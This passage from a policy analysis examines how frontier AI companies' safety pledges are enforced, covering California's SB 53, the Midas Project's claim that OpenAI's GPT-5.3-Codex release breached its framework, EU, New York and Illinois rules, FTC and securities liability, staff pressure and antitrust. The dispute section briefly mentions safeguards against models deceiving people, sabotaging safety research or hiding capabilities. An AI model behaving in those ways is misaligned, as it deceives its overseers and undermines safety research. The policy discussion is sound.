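SB 53 does little to stop a company from weakening its safety framework. The company may do so at any time, provided it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. It could apparently change a rule, launch a model the next day, and tell the public about the change three weeks later. Requiring companies to publish changes before relying on them would prevent this.

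### The alleged breach by OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as part of its effort to regain the lead in AI coding. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had caught xAI missing its deadline, soon alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

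According to the Midas Project, the framework required special safeguards to stop any model at this level from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report published with the model.

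Even on OpenAI's reading, the model's degree of autonomy matters. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, but it also said it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework ambiguous at all.

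OpenAI's interpretation may be right, but its timing was poor. If a company explains a safety rule in the same report that announces a product, outsiders can't tell whether it is describing what it always meant or making an exception for the launch. An internal memo that applied the same interpretation before the tests would support OpenAI. The company could have avoided the dispute by openly amending the framework, as the law allows.

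The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No official finding for or against OpenAI appears to be public. Still, the allegation made OpenAI argue that it had complied with the law, which it would not have had to do a few months earlier.

By August, OpenAI wanted the law to go further. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had lobbied against the legislation in 2025, and that one expert thought stricter rules could help it by hindering its competitors. OpenAI may also have been trying to repair its reputation after the break-in at Hugging Face. But a company that already has to keep its promises also has an honest reason to want its rivals bound, because keeping those promises then puts it at less of a disadvantage.

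### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act.

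Refusing to sign the code doesn't exempt Meta from the EU AI Act. Any company that offers a model with "systemic risk" in the EU must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies, while Meta must show that its own method is adequate. Signing also commits a company to more specific requirements than the Act's general duties. For example, signatories must give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model, and must not proceed with a model unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

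Since August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to fine these companies up to €15 million or 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, so a fine in 2026 could reach about $138 million. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was roughly $33 billion, which would raise the maximum in 2027 to about $1 billion or more. Unlike California's penalty, a fine that large could outweigh the profit from an early launch, though regulators rarely impose the maximum.

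New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act mostly follows California's approach, in which large developers publish a framework and face penalties for breaking it. New York allows higher penalties than California, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident.

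Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. An auditor who sees test results and internal messages can find breaches that nobody could find from a company's website. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the doubts about independence that critics raised over the White House Accord apply too. Auditing whether a company follows its own framework also doesn't strengthen a weak framework.

### False statements to customers

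A developer that breaks a safety promise may also have deceived its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has used this power for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which were often voluntary too.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek a large penalty if the company later violates an FTC order. In 2012, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and accepted an order that restricted its future conduct. The FTC later accused it of violating that order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

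This approach is harder to apply to frontier AI. Many people care whether an app sells their location, but the FTC might struggle to show that a promise to test models for biological weapons risks affected customers' decisions. A company that announces it is dropping a promise has not deceived anyone who buys afterwards. The people most at risk from a dangerous model may also never have been its customers.

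Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The FTC does not appear to have publicly accused any of them of breaking a safety pledge. Its chairman helps lead the task force that monitors the White House Accord, so the agency should at least hear about missed deadlines.

States can bring similar cases. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, and seeks to stop the alleged conduct and hold Altman personally liable. The state alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was dangerous, so a court might decide the case on harm to users without settling whether a frontier safety pledge is enforceable.

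Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a private lawsuit in Hawaii. The plaintiff wanted a court to pause OpenAI's products there until the company adopted safety measures it had itself called necessary, including its published framework and its promise of 20% for safety research. He described the promise as 20% of the company's "resources", which is broader than OpenAI's original pledge. He could not simply sue over a broken promise, so he had to argue that releasing AI without adequate safeguards was a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with the rights of the public.

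Elon Musk, who had a stronger personal connection to OpenAI as a founder and early donor, sued the company for abandoning its original mission. His claims had failed by June 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026).

### False statements to investors

Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November 2026 (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Its investors can now sue if it misleads them about something important, including safety. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX already faced the same rules, but AI is only part of what they sell.

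The strictest rule applies to the prospectus. Investors who bought shares in the offering can recover losses caused by an important false statement in it without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive them. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If a false statement about safety came to light and the price fell to $73 as a result, those investors could claim as much as $9.8 billion. But they couldn't recover anything under this rule if the price fell from $111.50, where the shares opened, to $90, because $90 is still above the offering price.

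For statements Anthropic makes later, investors would generally have to prove that it lied or was reckless. They would also need to point to a statement more specific than an expression of good intentions. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled shareholders when its chief executive broke the company's ethics code, because the code was aspirational. Lawsuits over statements about an actual safety record can do better. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's statements about how safe its mines were, and the case settled for $265 million.

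Securities law protects investors from being misled, not the public from unsafe models. If Anthropic skipped a test, launched early and made money, its shareholders would have no loss to recover. They would sue only after something had gone wrong and the share price had fallen.

A company can also protect itself by promising little and disclosing many risks. Anthropic described its purpose as developing AI for the benefit of humanity in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October. But it also warned that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic also told investors that its judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release might be wrong.

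Anthropic warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals with fewer restrictions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of its revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so even a short delay to a new model would be expensive.

Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that an earlier draft of the filing described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" but did not disclose how much it spent, though it had said elsewhere that safety took about 6% of its research computing in one week in July. It also told investors that it believed the market would reward reliable and trustworthy AI.

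The prospectus leaves Anthropic plenty of room to keep up with its rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. That may be slightly too strong, since the prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic was delaying its next model. But an investor who complained that Anthropic had put competition ahead of caution would have trouble claiming that the company hadn't warned them.

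Investors would also struggle to make Anthropic drop its safety promises, because the founders collectively hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. This protects the promises only for as long as the founders want to keep them.

### Staff, customers and watchdog groups

Employees are often the first to know that a company has skipped a test, and they can refuse to do the work, resign or tell a journalist. The best-documented case of such pressure succeeding concerns employees' freedom to speak. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between promising never to criticise the company and losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, had refused to sign. Within a week of the report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their shares and released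 most of them from the restriction.

OpenAI reversed that decision because of publicity, before any court or regulator forced it to. The change matters for safety pledges because former employees can now report a breach with less risk. But it did not slow OpenAI in its competition with other developers. The closest example involving a model is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose rollout OpenAI halted after its researchers raised concerns, though the company also had other reasons to stop.

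Staff do not always push for caution. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors who had dismissed Altman resigned, and he returned within days. The directors had not publicly given safety as their reason, so the employees were not rejecting a safety pledge. Still, many of them owned shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed. Anthropic's listing was expected to create thousands of paper millionaires, who would have financial reasons to dislike a long pause.

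Customers could punish a company for breaking a frontier safety pledge by leaving, but there is little sign that they have. Anthropic's sales suggest that customers move quickly to new models. Customers, especially banks and hospitals, may also care about safety, but they usually cannot see how long a company tested a model, while they can see that it writes better code. A large customer can also press for fewer restrictions. Amodei has cited Anthropic's clash with the US Department of War as one of the costly stands the company has taken.

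Watchdog groups have been better at exposing possible breaches than at preventing them. After the Midas Project pointed out that xAI's framework was late, xAI took another three months to finish it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, OpenAI defended the release and kept the model on sale. These groups matter more when a law is in force, because an attorney general can use their work to start an investigation.

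### The incentive to promise less

If the law punishes only companies that break their own promises, the safest response is to promise very little. Suppose a developer thinks it might want to launch a model next year after only one week of tests. A promise of six weeks could force it to choose between a late launch and a violation, while a promise of "appropriate" testing probably would not. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's minimum requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

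Some evidence suggests that companies now separate their legal duties from their more ambitious promises. Calvin accused Anthropic of being the first to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a list reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he claimed that the document contained nothing binding about models the company uses internally. OpenAI also has a separate document on legal requirements. If California can enforce only the compliance document, a company could break its better-known policy without violating its framework under SB 53.

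Amodei replied to Calvin by listing decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, including its support for SB 53 and the delay of Mythos. These decisions are evidence that the company sometimes accepts a burden, but they don't address the complaint about the document. A better defence is that companies need a stable text for regulators and a more experimental one for themselves. If every ambitious goal became a legal duty, Anthropic might stop publishing such goals.

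SB 53 should not be blamed for every weakened promise. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, but it cited rivals, politics and the difficulty of measuring risk. A separate compliance document would also have reduced any legal need to change the main policy.

Legislators can limit vagueness by specifying part of the promise. California's law lists the subjects a framework must cover, and the EU code gives more detail on how a company should assess and reduce risks. A law could also require each company to state its thresholds in a form that outsiders could test, while letting the company choose the level. Companies might still choose very different levels, but the public could compare them. The ban on misleading statements also helps, because a company that advertises a strict policy and follows a looser one may have to explain the difference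 in court.

### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

Companies could reduce the competitive pressure on one another by all agreeing to test each new model for six weeks before release. But American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. An agreement to delay new models resembles an agreement to restrict supply, whatever its purpose.

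Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of cooperation between competitors. In 1969, the US government accused the big carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies had presented the programme as a way to reduce smog, but the government alleged that they had agreed not to compete to do it first. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies could likewise agree on a low safety standard and call it an industry norm.

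Regulators' caution can also discourage an agreement that would help the public. In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation within weeks and closed it in February 2020 without taking action. The carmakers had apparently done nothing illegal, but their experience would make a company's lawyers nervous about joining a pledge that the White House disliked.

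Antitrust law is a weak excuse for doing nothing, because it does not stop a company from slowing down alone. Anthropic did not need a rival's permission to postpone its next model, and Altman has acknowledged that OpenAI can act on safety without an antitrust exemption. A company can also publish its own rule and hope that others copy it, as long as the companies have not secretly agreed to this.

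Companies face less antitrust risk when they share information about a new way around safeguards or develop a common test for dangerous capabilities, because each remains free to decide when to launch. Courts usually weigh the benefits of such arrangements against any harm to competition. A shared launch schedule or a cap on training would be much harder to defend. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, since antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government. If Congress passed such a law, each company would be required to wait and would not need an agreement with its rivals.
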